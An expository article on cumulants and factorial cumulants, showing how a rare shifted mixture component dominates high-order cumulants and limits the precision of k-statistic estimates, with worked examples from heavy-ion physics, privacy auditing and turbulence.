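# Small mixture components in high-order cumulants, and the variance of their estimates

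## Cumulants, mixtures and estimates from samples

Cumulants are numbers that describe a probability distribution, one for each order 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first is the mean and the second is the variance. The later ones measure how the distribution departs from the bell-shaped normal curve. Thorvald Thiele introduced them in 1889 as semi-invariants, and Ronald Fisher and John Wishart first called them cumulants in 1932. Nuclear physicists now use them to look for phase transitions in colliding nuclei. In finance, the third and fourth are more familiar in rescaled form, as skewness and kurtosis.

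Higher-order cumulants matter most when a distribution has a rare component. Suppose that 9,999 draws in every 10,000 come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the remaining one comes from a second normal distribution with the same spread, centred on 10. The second component moves the overall mean from 0 to 0.001 and the variance from 1 to 1.01. Both changes are smaller than the typical sampling error with 10,000 draws, so the mean and variance are of little help in detecting it. Higher-order cumulants can consist almost entirely of the second component's contribution, but they are harder to estimate because the sample has to contain the rare draws.

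### From moments to cumulants

The moment of order n of a random quantity X is E[Xⁿ], the average of Xⁿ over the whole distribution. The central moment μₙ = E[(X − E[X])ⁿ] is the same average with the mean subtracted from X first. Higher-order moments give more weight to large values. A draw of 10 counts ten times as much as a draw of 1 in the first moment, and a million times as much in the sixth.

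A single function contains all the moments. It is the moment generating function, M(t) = E[exp(tX)]. Written out as a power series, it reads

M(t) = 1 + t·E[X] + t²·E[X²]/2! + t³·E[X³]/3! + …

and so its n-th derivative at t = 0 is E[Xⁿ]. This looks circular, since one seems to need the moments to write the function down. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Cumulants, and Cumulant Generating Functions* (2024), recalls that he missed the point as a student for just that reason. The function is useful when some shortcut gives M(t) directly, and differentiation then yields every moment in turn.

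The cumulant generating function is the logarithm, K(t) = log M(t), and the cumulant κₙ is the n-th derivative of K at t = 0. Since M(0) = 1, the first derivative is simply the mean. The second is E[X²] − (E[X])², the variance. Asakawa and Kitazawa (2016), in *Fluctuations of conserved charges in relativistic heavy ion collisions*, carry the calculation to fourth order:

κ₁ = E[X]

κ₂ = μ₂

κ₃ = μ₃

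κ₄ = μ₄ − 3μ₂²

The term 3μ₂² subtracted in the last line is the fourth central moment of a normal distribution with the same variance, so κ₄ is the difference between μ₄ and that normal value. *Proton Number Fluctuations in Au+Au and Ag+Ag Collisions at √sNN=2.4 GeV* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a recursion that builds each higher cumulant from the central moments and the lower cumulants. At sixth order it gives κ₆ = μ₆ − 15μ₄μ₂ − 10μ₃² + 30μ₂³. Skewness is κ₃ divided by the cube of the standard deviation, and excess kurtosis is κ₄ divided by its fourth power. Some heavy-tailed distributions have infinite moments from a certain order on, so their cumulants are undefined at those orders.

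Anyone who finds the formula for κ₄ unenlightening is in good company. Shalizi writes that he has no intuition for what the fourth cumulant measures, or any later one. What recommends these particular combinations of moments is how they behave under addition. If X and Y are independent, the average of exp(t(X + Y)) is the product of the separate averages, so the two functions M multiply. Their logarithms therefore add, and so do the derivatives of the logarithms:

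κₙ(X + Y) = κₙ(X) + κₙ(Y), at every order n.

Central moments have this property only up to order 3. The same definition also implies that adding a constant to X changes only κ₁, and that multiplying X by a constant a multiplies κₙ by aⁿ.

For a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, K(t) = mt + σ²t²/2. This polynomial has degree 2, so its derivatives of order 3 and above are zero, and so are the distribution's cumulants of those orders. A distribution with a nonzero κ₃ or κ₆ is therefore not normal. Normal distributions are the only ones with finitely many nonzero cumulants, counting a constant as a normal distribution with zero standard deviation.

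Together, the two properties explain why sums tend to look normal. The sum of 100 independent copies of X has cumulants 100 times those of X, but its standard deviation is only 10 times as large. Its skewness is therefore a tenth of X's, and its excess kurtosis is a hundredth.

### A mixture is different from a sum

The distribution with the rare second group is a mixture. Each draw from a mixture selects one of the groups, called components, at random and then takes a value from that component. A component's weight is the probability of selecting it. In a mixture of two, the main component, called the bulk, has weight 1 − ε and standard deviation σ, and the small component has weight ε. The offset Δ is the distance from the mean of the bulk to the mean of the small component, and the relative offset is r = Δ/σ. In the opening example, ε = 0.0001, and both Δ and r equal 10.

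Mixing two distributions is different from adding two variables, although everyday language describes both as putting a little of one thing into a lot of another. If A is drawn from the bulk and B independently from the second group, the weighted sum 0.9999·A + 0.0001·B has mean 0.001, the same as the mixture. By the rules above, its n-th cumulant is 0.9999ⁿ·κₙ(A) + 0.0001ⁿ·κₙ(B), so its variance is 0.9998 and all its higher cumulants are zero. The sum is therefore normal and slightly narrower than the bulk, and a value near 10 practically never occurs. The unweighted sum A + B is also exactly normal, with mean 10 and variance 2.

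In the mixture the value 10 survives undiluted. One draw in ten thousand really does land near it, and the high powers in the moments then magnify that draw. The algebra differs accordingly. For a mixture, the functions M(t) of the components combine as a weighted average, and so do the moments E[Xⁿ]. The logarithm comes afterwards, and the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. Already the variance acquires a term that neither component has by itself:

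κ₂ = (1 − ε)·(variance of the bulk) + ε·(variance of the small component) + ε(1 − ε)Δ².

With the numbers above, the last term is the 0.01 by which the variance rose.

The table sets the two constructions side by side.

| | Weighted sum 0.9999·A + 0.0001·B | Mixture with weights 0.9999 and 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Each value contains | a part of both A and B | a draw from one group only |
| Mean | 0.001 | 0.001 |
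| Variance | 0.9998 | 1.01 |
| Cumulants above order 2 | all zero | nonzero |

When both components have the same shape and differ only in position, as here, a draw from the mixture equals a draw from the bulk plus the offset Δ times a switch that is 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. Asakawa and Kitazawa's formulas for the binomial distribution, with a single trial, give the switch's first four cumulants as ε, ε(1 − ε), ε(1 − ε)(1 − 2ε) and ε(1 − ε)(1 − 6ε + 6ε²). For small ε all four are close to ε, so the switch times Δ contributes about ε·Δⁿ to the mixture's nth cumulant.

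### Counts and factorial cumulants

People often apply cumulants to counts, such as the number of protons in a detector or electrons that have passed through a device. The normal distribution is an awkward baseline for counts, since even unrelated particles produce nonzero cumulants at all orders. The natural baseline is the Poisson distribution, which describes the number of events when many independent chances each have a tiny probability of success. With an average count of λ, its cumulant generating function is λ(exp(t) − 1). Every derivative of this function at zero equals λ, so every cumulant equals λ. A κ₄ of 20 is therefore expected when a detector records 20 unrelated particles on average.

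Factorial cumulants remove this baseline. To define them, replace exp(t) by a new variable s, so that the generating function becomes log E[sˣ], with the count X as the exponent of s. The factorial cumulant Cₙ is its n-th derivative with respect to s at s = 1. The first four, in terms of ordinary cumulants, are

C₁ = κ₁

C₂ = κ₂ − κ₁

C₃ = κ₃ − 3κ₂ + 2κ₁

C₄ = κ₄ − 6κ₃ + 11κ₂ − 6κ₁

*Properties and uses of factorial cumulants in relativistic heavy-ion collisions* (Kitazawa and Luo, 2017) points out that the new generating function for a Poisson count is λ(s − 1). This is linear in s, so C₂ and all higher orders vanish. *Mapping the Phases of Quantum Chromodynamics with Beam Energy Scan* (2019) gives a physical reason. Suppose each particle falls at random into the left or right half of the detector. If the total count is Poisson, the counts in the two halves are independent. Any other distribution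 of the total would create a correlation between them.

If particles arrive in pairs and the number of pairs is Poisson with an average of 10, the average number of particles is again 20. The first four ordinary cumulants are then 20, 40, 80 and 160, and this growth could suggest complicated many-particle effects. The first four factorial cumulants are 20, 20, 0 and 0. The nonzero value at order 2 reflects the pairs, and the zeros at orders 3 and 4 correctly show that there are no groups of three or four.

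Physicists use different symbols for cumulants. Xu and colleagues and the STAR experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory write Cₙ for the ordinary cumulant and κₙ for the factorial one, the reverse of the notation above. The HADES experiment at the GSI laboratory in Germany writes Kₙ for the ordinary cumulant and Cₙ for the factorial one. Anyone comparing results across these groups has to check the definitions first, because a Poisson count has a C₄ of zero if C₄ is the factorial cumulant, but not if it is the ordinary one.

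### Estimating a cumulant from a sample

So far the distribution was known, but in practice κₙ must be estimated from N draws. The most direct way is the plug-in estimate, which replaces each average over the distribution in the formula for κₙ with the sample average. Balakrishnan (2016) works this out for the variance and the skewness in *Lecture 13* of a course on mathematical statistics. The plug-in estimate of κ₄ is m₄ − 3m₂², where mᵢ is the i-th central moment of the sample, the average of (x − x̄)ⁱ over the N draws.

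Plug-in estimates have a small bias, which is the average estimate over many imagined samples minus the true value. The plug-in variance is too low on average because it uses distances from the sample mean, which is computed from the same draws and so lies closer to them than the true mean does. With 10 draws, the plug-in variance averages nine-tenths of the true variance.

The k-statistic kₙ, which goes back to a 1928 paper by Fisher, has no bias. MathWorld's *k Statistic* defines it as the only symmetric unbiased estimator of κₙ, where "symmetric" means that the order of the draws makes no difference. For orders 2 to 4 the documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, gives

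k₂ = N·m₂ / (N − 1)

k₃ = N²·m₃ / [(N − 1)(N − 2)]

k₄ = N²·[(N + 1)m₄ − 3(N − 1)m₂²] / [(N − 1)(N − 2)(N − 3)]

SciPy stops there, but *A Tutorial on Multivariate k-Statistics and their Computation* (2020) gives a general formula for any order and discusses the computing time, which also becomes a problem. MathWorld also credits Paul Halmos with a 1946 result that no unbiased estimator of κₙ has a smaller variance than the k-statistic. This result covers only estimators that are unbiased for every distribution, so someone who knows part of the distribution's shape may be able to do better.

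The variance of kₙ, which measures how widely the estimate scatters from one sample of size N to the next, is usually a far larger problem than the bias of the plug-in estimate. For 100 draws from a standard normal distribution, where κ₄ is exactly 0, the plug-in estimate averages about −0.06 and k₄ averages 0. But k₄ has a standard deviation of about 0.5, by the formula in SciPy's notes on these variances, which is about eight times the bias it removes. A simulated example in SciPy's documentation shows the same for the third order, where the two estimates differ much less from each other than from the true value of 0. One sample of 100 normal draws gave a plug-in value of −0.631 and a k-statistic of −0.651. With 1,000 draws, the values were 0.0282 and 0.0283.

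The relative error of an estimate is its standard deviation divided by the true value, so it measures scatter against the size of the quantity being estimated. It is undefined when the true value is 0, as for the higher cumulants of a normal distribution, and only the absolute scatter is useful then. The simplest case is the weight ε itself, estimated by the share of the sample that comes from the small component. Balakrishnan's formula for an estimated probability gives this share a variance of ε(1 − ε)/N. With ε = 0.0001 and 10,000 draws, the standard deviation is 0.0001, which is a relative error of 100 per cent. A million draws reduce it to 10 per cent. For small ε, the relative error is about 1/√(Nε), so it depends on the expected number of draws from the small component. This rare-draw count, Nε, is 1 in the first case and 100 in the second.

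An unbiased estimator can still have a very large relative error. Suppose an estimator returns 0 for 99 samples in 100 and a hundred times the true value for the other one. It is unbiased, but its relative error is close to 1,000 per cent, and nearly everyone who uses it will conclude that the true value is zero. The k-statistics of a distribution with a rare component can come close to this, because the variance of kₙ contains the term κ₂ₙ/N, where κ₂ₙ is the cumulant of twice the order.

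## A normal bulk with one draw in ten thousand from elsewhere

The cumulants of the opening example have an exact formula at every order, and the derivation is short.

### Deriving the rule

Write Z for a draw from the bulk and B for the switch, which is 1 with probability ε and otherwise 0. A draw from the mixture is then

X = Z + Δ·B

and since Z and B are independent, the cumulants of Z and Δ·B add. This is compatible with the difference between mixtures and sums, because Z and Δ·B are not the two components. Z is noise that every draw contains, and Δ·B is nearly always zero.

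The average of exp(tΔB) is (1 − ε) + ε·exp(Δt), so the cumulant generating function of X is

K(t) = K_Z(t) + log(1 − ε + ε·exp(Δt))

and n derivatives at t = 0 give

κₙ(X) = κₙ(Z) + Δⁿ·bₙ(ε).

Here bₙ(ε) is the n-th cumulant of the switch. The switch takes only the values 0 and 1, so it has a Bernoulli distribution, and the bₙ(ε) are Bernoulli cumulants. The derivation works for any bulk that has cumulants, normal or not, as long as the small component is a shifted copy of it. Bzdak, Koch and colleagues (2018), in *Large proton cumulants from the superposition of ordinary multiplicity distributions*, found the same structure in the factorial cumulants of particle counts and also identified the factors in ε as Bernoulli cumulants.

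A recursion produces the bₙ one after another:

bₙ₊₁(ε) = ε(1 − ε)·(the derivative of bₙ with respect to ε).

It starts from b₁ = ε. The derivative of ε is 1, so b₂ = ε(1 − ε), and the next two steps give the third and fourth cumulants listed earlier. After them come

b₅ = ε(1 − ε)(1 − 2ε)(1 − 12ε + 12ε²)

b₆ = ε(1 − ε)[1 − 30ε(1 − ε)(1 − 2ε)²].

The moments of the switch explain why every bₙ is close to ε when ε is small. Since 0ⁿ = 0 and 1ⁿ = 1, every moment E[Bⁿ] is exactly ε. A cumulant differs from the moment of the same order only by products of two or more lower moments, and such a product is at most ε². Dropping the products leaves the rule

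κₙ(X) ≈ κₙ(Z) + ε·Δⁿ.

### Orders one to six

The table applies the formula to ε = 0.0001, σ = 1 and Δ = 10.

| Order | Normal bulk | ε·Δⁿ | Exact contribution, Δⁿ·bₙ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.009999 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.09997 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.9993 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 9.985 |
| 6 | 0 | 100 | 99.69 |

The tenfold growth from one order to the next depends partly on the units. In units a hundred times larger, σ would be 0.01 and Δ 0.1, and the contributions would shrink tenfold at each order. Dividing by σⁿ removes the units and leaves ε·rⁿ, where r is the relative offset. This grows with the order only if r is greater than 1.

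A model with r below 1 comes from privacy auditing, where auditors plant artificial examples, called canaries, in a machine-learning system's training data and check whether the training process reveals them. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) models each training step as normal noise plus a signal of fixed size that is present with some probability, which is the formula X = Z + Δ·B. In the paper's experiment, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.6245 and the signal has size 1 and probability 0.0819, so r is only 0.38. Every cumulant above order 2 comes from the signal, including the third, which is about 0.063. Yet the skewness is only about 0.003, and summing the 2,500 training steps divides it by another 50, so the paper can treat the sum as normal.

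The small component dominates the moments only at a higher order than it dominates the cumulants. The standard normal has a fourth moment of 3 and a sixth moment of 15. A value of 10 with probability 0.0001 adds 1 and 100 to these, or about 1.06 and 115 once the component's own spread is included. Most of the fourth moment therefore still comes from the bulk, while most of the sixth comes from the component. The component is easier to detect in the fourth cumulant because that cumulant subtracts what a normal distribution would contribute.

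*A Tale of Tail Covariances (and Diversified Tails)* (2023) compares high moments to a filter that lets only the largest values through. Factoring the largest value in a sample out of the sum leaves every other value as a ratio below 1, raised to the order of the moment, and these powers shrink quickly as the order rises. In the sixth moment, one draw of 10 counts about as much as 1,372 draws of 3.

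### The crossover order depends on the bulk

The crossover order is the lowest order, from 2 up, at which the small component contributes more than the bulk. Order 1 is left out because the bulk's mean depends on where one puts the zero of the scale. For a normal bulk, the crossover order is 3 whenever ε·Δ² is less than σ², however small the offset, because the bulk contributes nothing at order 3.

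This result depends on the bulk being exactly normal, and few real bulks are. For example, the average of 100 independent exponential waiting times, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, has a histogram that looks close to normal, but its κ₃ is 0.2 and its κ₄ is 0.06. The small component contributes 0.1 to κ₃ and 1 to κ₄, so the crossover order rises from 3 to 4.

Some bulks have cumulants of about σⁿ at every order. The component then overtakes the bulk when ε·Δⁿ exceeds σⁿ, which happens at orders above

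n = ln(1/ε) / ln r.

A Poisson distribution with mean 1 fits this description exactly, since its cumulants and its standard deviation are all 1. With ε = 0.0001 and r = 10, the formula gives 4, the order at which the component and the bulk would tie. The component's exact contribution at that order is 0.9993, slightly less than the bulk's 1, so the crossover order is 5. Relative offsets of 3, 5 and 20 give crossover orders of 9, 6 and 4. The weight enters the formula only through its logarithm, so at r = 10 a component ten times rarer overtakes the bulk just one order later.

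With an exponential bulk, the small component's contribution must be much larger to exceed the bulk's own cumulants. An exponential distribution with standard deviation 1, shifted to mean 0, has κₙ = (n − 1)! for n ≥ 2. The next table compares these cumulants with the exact contributions of a component at Δ = 10.

| Order | Exponential bulk | Component, ε = 10⁻⁴ | Component, ε = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
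| 4 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 120 | 99.7 | 10.0 |
| 7 | 720 | 994 | 99.9 |
| 10 | 362,880 | 949,000 | 99,500 |
| 13 | 479 million | 596 million | 95.9 million |
| 14 | 6.23 billion | 1.97 billion | 0.92 billion |

Going from order n to order n + 1 multiplies ε·Δⁿ by 10 and the bulk's cumulant by n. The component's contribution therefore grows relative to the bulk's up to order 10 and shrinks relative to it after order 11. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the component's contribution is larger than the bulk's from order 7 to order 13. The approximation ε·Δⁿ would extend this range to order 15, but it is no longer accurate at those higher orders. At order 16 the component's exact contribution is again larger in size, but negative. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the component's contribution is always smaller than the bulk's, and comes closest at order 10, where it is 27 per cent of the bulk's cumulant.

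Below a weight of about one in 27,000, the component does not lead at any order. This is plausible because an exponential draw is more than 10 above its mean about once in 60,000 draws, so a component with a weight of one in 100,000 is rarer than the bulk's own draws at that distance. A normal bulk practically never produces a draw that far from its mean.

If the bulk's high moments are infinite, its cumulants can be compared with the component's contribution only up to some order. Student's t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, a heavy-tailed relative of the normal, has no finite cumulants from order 5 on. Rescaled to variance 1, it has κ₃ = 0 and κ₄ = 6. The component contributes 0.1 at order 3, which is more than the bulk, and 1 at order 4, which is less. At order 5 and above, the cumulants of the mixture do not exist, although ε·Δⁿ is finite. A k-statistic can still be computed at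 those orders, but it does not estimate anything. With 3 degrees of freedom, only the first two cumulants, the mean and the variance, are finite.

### Where ε·Δⁿ stops being accurate

The first correction to the rule is

bₙ(ε) = ε − (2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1)ε² + …

*Almost Sure Local Limit Theorem for the Dickman distribution* (2013) gives the full expansion, with coefficients built from Stirling numbers, which count the ways to divide n objects into a given number of groups. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide them into two groups, and each corresponds to a product of two moments of the switch, equal to ε². The number of these tiny products roughly doubles with each order.

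The correction is as large as the leading term near order

n = 1 + log₂(1/ε),

which is 14.3 for ε = 0.0001 and only 7.6 for ε = 0.01. The offset does not appear in this formula, so a component further away does not extend the range of the rule. In the example, the exact contribution is 5 per cent below ε·Δⁿ at order 10, 20 per cent below at order 12, 40 per cent at order 13 and 80 per cent at order 14. Past that point bₙ becomes negative, and at still higher orders it changes sign again and again.

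The correction arises because the switch allows at most one rare event per draw. If the number of rare events in a draw were instead a Poisson count with mean ε, the contribution would be exactly ε·Δⁿ at every order, because all cumulants of a Poisson count equal its mean. About one draw in 200 million would then contain two rare events and land near 20 instead of 10. Such draws would add (2Δ)ⁿ·ε²/2, or 2ⁿ⁻¹·ε²·Δⁿ, to the n-th moment, which is almost exactly the missing term. At order 14, the result therefore depends heavily on whether two rare events can coincide, and hardly any data set is large enough to show whether they can.

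The limit on the order also makes the crossover formula reliable only for relative offsets well above 2. With ε = 0.0001, r = 2 and a bulk whose cumulants are all 1, ln(1/ε)/ln r is 13.3, which implies a crossover at order 14. The exact contribution at that order is only 0.32, and it first exceeds 1 in absolute value at order 15, where it is −1.9.

### A component with a different spread

So far the small component has been a shifted copy of the bulk. If it has a shape of its own, the formula of Bzdak and colleagues becomes

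K(t) = K_bulk(t) + log(1 − ε + ε·exp(K_small(t) − K_bulk(t))).

For two normal distributions the difference in the exponent is Δt + vt²/2, where v is the variance of the small component minus that of the bulk. For small ε, the contributions are

order 2: ε(Δ² + v)

order 3: ε(Δ³ + 3Δv)

order 4: ε(Δ⁴ + 6Δ²v + 3v²)

order 5: ε(Δ⁵ + 10Δ³v + 15Δv²)

order 6: ε(Δ⁶ + 15Δ⁴v + 45Δ²v² + 15v³).

With v = 0 they reduce to ε·Δⁿ. The table gives the values for ε = 0.0001 and a standard normal bulk.

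| Small component | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 | Order 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset 10, standard deviation 0 | 0.0099 | 0.097 | 0.94 | 9.0 | 85 |
| Offset 10, standard deviation 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Offset 10, standard deviation 3 | 0.0108 | 0.124 | 1.50 | 19.0 | 250 |
| Offset 0, standard deviation 10 | 0.0099 | 0 | 2.94 | 0 | 1,455 |

The component's spread matters more at higher orders. The leading correction, relative to Δⁿ, is n(n − 1)/2 times v/Δ², and n(n − 1)/2 rises from 3 at order 3 to 15 at order 6. Tripling the component's standard deviation multiplies its contribution by 1.25 at order 3 and by 2.5 at order 6.

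In the last row, the component is centered on the bulk but ten times as wide. Its exact contribution at order 4 is 3ε(1 − ε)v², which is positive whether the component is wider or narrower than the bulk, because v is squared. The wide component adds about as much to the variance as the shifted one but nearly 15 times as much at order 6, because its contributions at even orders eventually grow faster than any power of a fixed offset. Its contributions at odd orders are zero by symmetry, so large even cumulants alongside small odd ones are a sign of extra spread on both sides.

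A narrow component in the middle of the bulk has almost no effect on the high-order cumulants. If the one draw in ten thousand is always exactly 0, it adds 0.0003 to the fourth cumulant and −0.0015 to the sixth. Most of the bulk's draws already lie near 0, and values near 0 contribute little when raised to high powers.

For counts, factorial cumulants are the appropriate choice here. Two Poisson distributions with different means also have different variances, so neither is a shifted copy of the other. But the logarithms of their generating functions, written with the variable s, differ by exactly Δ(s − 1). The formula of Bzdak and colleagues then gives Cₙ = Δⁿ·bₙ(ε) from order 2 on, with no correction for unequal spread. Suppose the bulk is Poisson with mean 20 and one observation in ten thousand comes from a Poisson distribution with mean 30. The fourth factorial cumulant is 1.0, all of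 it due to the small component. The fourth ordinary cumulant is 21.7, of which the bulk contributes 20.

### Recovering the offset and the weight

If the component dominates two successive orders, dividing one cumulant by the other cancels the weight:

κₙ₊₁/κₙ ≈ Δ, and then ε ≈ κₙ/Δⁿ.

In the example, κ₄/κ₃ is 9.996, κ₅/κ₄ is 9.992 and κ₆/κ₅ is 9.984. The first ratio and κ₃ give a weight of 0.0001001. The ratios are slightly below 10 because bₙ₊₁/bₙ is about 1 − 2ⁿ⁻¹ε. If the component lies below the bulk, Δ is negative, so the ratios are negative and the cumulants alternate in sign.

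All this assumes that we have the true cumulants, not noisy estimates, and that the bulk contributes little at the orders used. Starting one order too low gives κ₃/κ₂ = 0.099, which is wrong by a factor of a hundred, because nearly all of κ₂ comes from the bulk. Bzdak and colleagues advise against using the second order of their proton data for the same reason.

An exponential bulk causes subtler errors. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the ratio climbs to 9.61 between orders 10 and 11 and then falls. As an estimate of the offset, 9.61 is only 4 per cent off, but the weight computed from it and κ₁₀ would be nearly twice the true weight. This is because raising the offset to the tenth power magnifies its error, and because the bulk supplies more than a quarter of κ₁₀. If the bulk's cumulants are known, it is better to subtract them first.

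Several consecutive ratios also provide a check on the spread. For the component with standard deviation 3, the ratios are 12.1, 12.6 and 13.2, which exceed the offset and keep rising. For the component with no spread, they fall from 9.7 to 9.6 to 9.5. A steady drift like this suggests unequal spreads, though a bulk that is not normal can also produce one.

### Different distributions with the same low orders

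Agreement with the rule at a few orders does not prove that a small component exists, and one may exist even when the low-order cumulants look normal. How much probability could a distribution place exactly at 10 if its first four cumulants were those of the standard normal (0, 1, 0 and 0)?

This is a version of the classical moment problem. Dagan and Feldman (2019), in *Interaction is Necessary for Distributed Learning with Privacy or Communication Constraints*, use tools from it to build pairs of distributions that have nearly matching moments but lie almost entirely in different places. The argument for an upper limit is simple. Take a polynomial q of degree 2 with q(10) = 1. Its square is never negative, so the probability at 10 is at most the average of q². But q² has degree 4, and so its average is the same for every distribution with these four moments. The best choice of q gives the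 limit

1 / [p₀(10)² + p₁(10)² + p₂(10)²]

with p₀ = 1, p₁ = x and p₂ = (x² − 1)/√2. The three squares add up to about 5,000, so the limit is 0.0002. With six matching moments, the sum also includes the square of p₃ = (x³ − 3x)/√6, and the limit drops to 0.0000062.

A component of weight 0.0001 at 10 can thus hide from the first four cumulants but not from the first six. A distribution that reaches the limit of 0.0002 has only three possible values:

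| Value | Probability |
|---|---|
| −1.096 | 45.0 per cent |
| 0.894 | 55.0 per cent |
| 10 | 0.02 per cent |

Its mean is 0, its variance is 1, and its third and fourth cumulants are 0, as for a standard normal. Its fifth cumulant is about 20 and its sixth is about 186. A half-and-half mixture of this distribution with a standard normal has the same first four cumulants and a weight of 0.0001 at 10. The rest of the mixture has a fourth cumulant low enough to cancel the component's contribution, so the fourth cumulant of 1 in the original example depends on the bulk being normal.

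Bzdak and colleagues faced the same ambiguity with real data. Their mixture model of proton counts reproduces the first four factorial cumulants and predicts about −2,645 at order 5 and 40,900 at order 6. They then added correction terms to a Poisson distribution to build another distribution with the same first four, and got −200 at order 5 and 4,220 at order 6. The mixture has a visible shoulder at low counts, which is much smaller in the other distribution. When they made the fifth and sixth orders as large as in the mixture, a similar shoulder appeared. So the higher orders helped to distinguish the two explanations, at least among the distributions they tried.

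Distributions with the same low-order moments can have their bulk in different places. *Distributionally Robust Search* (2026) constructs pairs of distributions on the integers from 0 to n − 1 that share their first k moments but concentrate most of their probability at different points. The distance between these points can be of order n/k. In one example on the integers from 0 to 40, four moments match, but the main peak is at 14 in one distribution and at 22 in the other. Small probabilities elsewhere make the moments equal. Matching more moments reduces the possible distance between the peaks, but only in proportion to 1/k.

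The complete sequence of cumulants does identify a mixture of two normal distributions because, as Agrawal and colleagues point out, M(t) is finite for all t near zero. For distributions in general, even the complete sequence may not be enough. *New Sufficient Conditions for Moment-determinacy via the Probability Density Tails* (2025) quotes a condition requiring that the even moments do not grow too fast. If the sum of E[X²ⁿ]^(−1/(2n)) over all n is infinite, no other distribution has the same moments. The lognormal distribution, which is the distribution of the exponential of a normal variable, fails this test. All its moments are finite, but infinitely many other distributions share them all.

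## The same mixture seen through samples of different sizes

The example mixture (ε = 0.0001, σ = 1, Δ = 10) has κ₄ = 0.9993. A laboratory with only N draws from it must estimate κ₄ with the k-statistic k₄. Whether the estimate is close to the true value depends on how many of the N draws come from the rare component.

### What each draw adds to a k-statistic

In a large sample, a k-statistic is approximately the average of a fixed polynomial evaluated at each of the N draws. For k₄ and a standard normal bulk, the polynomial is x⁴ − 6x² + 3. The x⁴ term comes from m₄ and the −6x² term from subtracting 3m₂². Over the bulk, the polynomial averages 0 and its square averages 24, so the bulk gives k₄ a variance of 24/N.

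The same happens at every order. The polynomial for kₙ is the Hermite polynomial of degree n, whose square averages n! under the standard normal. A normal bulk with standard deviation σ therefore contributes

n!·σ²ⁿ/N

to the variance of kₙ. Bzdak and Koch (2018), in *Mapping the QCD phase diagram with statistics friendly distributions*, give the same expression for the factorial cumulants of a Poisson count, with the mean count in place of σ².

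A rare draw goes into the same polynomial with a value near Δ, where the leading power swamps the other terms. It adds about Δⁿ/N to kₙ. Since a share ε of the draws does this, the small component contributes about

ε·Δ²ⁿ/N

to the variance. With Δ = 10 and n = 4, one rare draw adds about 10,000/N to the estimate, which makes the later arithmetic easy.

The complete variance has more terms. Fisher worked out the general pattern in 1929, and Speed (1986), in *Cumulants and Partition Lattices II*, gives a compact proof. The variance of kₙ is a sum of products of cumulants, and within each product the orders add up to 2n. For k₄ and large N, the formula in SciPy's documentation becomes

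N·var(k₄) ≈ κ₈ + 16κ₂κ₆ + 48κ₃κ₅ + 34κ₄² + 72κ₂²κ₄ + 144κ₂κ₃² + 24κ₂⁴.

In the example the terms have these values:

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| κ₈ | 9,873 |
| 16κ₂κ₆ | 1,611 |
| 72κ₂²κ₄ | 73 |
| 48κ₃κ₅ | 48 |
| 34κ₄² | 34 |
| 24κ₂⁴ | 25 |
| 144κ₂κ₃² | 1.5 |
| Sum | 11,666 |

The derivation above includes κ₈, which is nearly ε·Δ⁸, and 24κ₂⁴, the noise of the bulk. It omits 16κ₂κ₆, which comes from the spread within the small component.

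### A floor that no order removes

Dividing the two main contributions by the square of the true component term, ε·Δⁿ, gives the relative error:

(relative error)² ≈ 1/(Nε) + n!/(Nε²r²ⁿ).

The term with n! is the noise from the bulk. Going from order n to order n + 1 multiplies it by (n + 1)/r², so it shrinks until n is close to r², which is about order 100 when r = 10. Most of the reduction comes much earlier. With a million draws, the bulk adds 0.02 to the squared relative error at order 2, 0.0006 at order 3 and 0.000024 at order 4.

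For a million draws, the part 1/(Nε) is 0.01 whatever the order or offset, so the relative error is at least 1/√(Nε), or 10 per cent. If the component sat at 100 instead of 10, its contribution to κ₄ would be ten thousand times as large, but the relative error would still be 10 per cent. Every high-order estimate is roughly the number of rare draws times Δⁿ/N, so it has the same relative error as the share of rare draws in the sample.

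The same problem arises in turbulence measurement. *Accurate estimation of third-order moments from turbulence measurements* (2009) uses the ratio E[X⁶]/(E[X³])² to decide how long a wind or water record must be. If the ratio is about 1, a thousand independent samples may be enough. For the example mixture the ratio is about 12,300, so the same standard would require about 12 million draws, of which about 1,200 would come from the rare component.

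At order 3, a better estimator can reduce the variance somewhat if the mean is known to be zero. Many people then use the plain average of x³, but Schefczik and Hägele (2019), in *Ready-to-Use Unbiased Estimators for Multivariate Cumulants*, found to their surprise that this is worse than k₃, which does not use the known mean. They derive a replacement that cuts the variance by a factor of up to 5/2. For a pure normal distribution, the plain average of x³ has variance 15/N and k₃ has 6/N. In the example mixture, centred on its mean, the variances are 130/N and 115/N. The improvement is smaller because k₃ reduces noise from the bulk, which accounts for little of the variance here, while the rare draws contribute about as much scatter as before.

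### Spread inside the component

The floor assumes that every rare draw lands exactly at Δ. But in the example the rare draws scatter around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and high powers magnify the scatter. A draw at 9 adds 6,078/N to k₄, while a draw at 11 adds 13,918/N, which is 2.3 times as much. In k₁₀ the ratio is 9.3.

Moving a rare draw by one standard deviation changes its n-th power by a fraction of about n/r. The contributions of single rare draws therefore have a relative variance of about n²/r², and the floor term becomes

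(1 + n²/r² + …)/(Nε).

For n = 4 and r = 10, the correction is 0.16, the ratio of 16κ₂κ₆ to κ₈ in the table above. With the omitted terms included, the whole factor grows roughly like exp(n²/r²). The correction is therefore small while n is well below r, but soon becomes large as n increases further.

The errors below are for a million draws. At order 2, they apply to the component's contribution alone and are calculated as if the laboratory knew the variance of the bulk exactly.

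| Order | Relative error, two-term formula | Relative error, with spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.3 per cent | 17.4 per cent |
| 3 | 10.3 per cent | 10.7 per cent |
| 4 | 10.0 per cent | 10.8 per cent |
| 5 | 10.0 per cent | 11.3 per cent |
| 6 | 10.0 per cent | 11.8 per cent |
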